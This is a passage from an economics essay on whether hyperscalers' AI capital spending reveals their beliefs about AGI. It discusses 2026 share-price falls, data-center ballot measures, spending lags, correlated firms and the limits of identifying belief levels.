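This is evidence that DeepSeek did not persuade the companies to build much less. It does not show that DeepSeek made them more confident, because nobody knows what they would have spent if R1 had never appeared.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

A fall in share prices could reduce funding without changing executives' beliefs. In June 2026 Alphabet said it was raising $80 billion by selling shares (Veiga, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). A company whose share price falls 13% has to sell 15% more shares to raise the same amount.

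In October, though, spending was partly the cause of the fall in share prices. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares dropped 13% after it reported its third-quarter capex and negative free cash flow. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to the hyperscalers' spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. An analyst who treated the fall as an outside shock to funding would partly reverse cause and effect.

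The November fall had a more independent cause. In the midterm elections, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

But the votes threatened supply as well as funding. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering sites abroad. The analyst Dan Ives estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the country would never go ahead. A hyperscaler might therefore cut its 2027 plans because it is short of permits, even if its view of AGI has not changed.

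Comparing companies would help only a little. CoreWeave's shares were down 9% that day and Microsoft's 2.8%, so CoreWeave's funding probably suffered more. CoreWeave also depends much more on new data centers, so limits on construction would hurt it more even if its funding were secure.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signaled during the October fall that they would keep spending heavily. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion. The companies announced these plans with the results that unsettled investors, so the plans can't be responses to the fall. They also predate the election, and the next quarterly updates are due in early 2027. Ives still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth in spending would peak that year instead of in 2028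 or 2029.

A proposed tax change might provide a narrower test. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* describes plans to deny bonus depreciation to businesses that control AI data centers. If Congress passed one, a researcher could compare the spending of those businesses with that of companies that kept the write-off. But Senator Mark Warner's version would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, less than 3% of the hyperscalers' estimated capex for 2027 alone, so the effect on spending might be too small to detect.

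### Old commitments and too few companies

Companies order buildings and chips years ahead, so capex responds slowly to news. Suppose good news makes a company want to spend 40 more a year, but because of contracts and construction times, it can make only a quarter of that change in the first year and three-quarters by the second. In year two, bad news makes it want to spend 20 less a year, and it adjusts at the same pace.

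| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the good news | +10 | +30 | +40 | +40 |
| Effect of the bad news | 0 | −5 | −15 | −20 |
| Spending compared with the original level | +10 | +25 | +25 | +20 |

Spending rises by 15 in the year of the bad news. An observer who matched each year's news to that year's capex would conclude that bad news encourages investment. New orders and changes in guidance respond to news sooner, but companies rarely say how much of a year's spending they could still cancel.

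The small number of hyperscalers is harder to overcome. Five companies that respond to the same event don't provide five independent tests of it. If the correlation between their spending changes is ρ, n companies are as informative about a shared event as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five companies and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 companies. Suppose each company's annual spending growth also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An event would have to change average growth by about 51 points to give a standard test an 80% chance of detecting it.

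Comparing companies that an event affects differently removes the variation they share, but five companies allow few comparisons. Suppose an event affects two of them most, and those two then cut their spending the most. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so chance alone would produce this result one time in ten, and economists usually want that probability to be below one in 20.

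More events would help. Andrews and Farboodi could average bond yields over 30 model releases because yields change every day, whereas hyperscalers usually update their guidance four times a year. By the time enough events had accumulated, the companies might respond to news quite differently.

### Changes in belief and its level

If an event changed beliefs and little else, an analyst with a separate measure of how far beliefs moved could estimate a, the response of spending to belief. The analyst could then infer later changes in belief from later changes in spending, as long as everything else stayed the same.

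The level of belief is still unknown, because k drops out of the equation for changes. Suppose a company invests 100, and its funding accounts for 20 of that. If a is 2, its belief is 20% when k is 40 and 30% when k is 20. To choose between them, the analyst needs another assumption, such as one about how much the company would invest to serve ordinary cloud customers.

The problem remains with a more realistic demand curve. In the earlier example where each extra unit of capacity is worth less than the one before, a firm that gives AGI a 20% chance buys 14 units if a dollar is worth the same with and without AGI. A firm that gives AGI a 40% chance also buys 14 if a dollar is worth only 0.375 times as much with AGI as without it. If both see evidence that doubles the odds of AGI, the first firm's estimate rises to 33% and the second's to 57%, and both now buy 22 units. Their purchases would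 stay identical after further evidence of this kind, so the analyst would have to assume what a dollar is worth with AGI to tell the firms apart.
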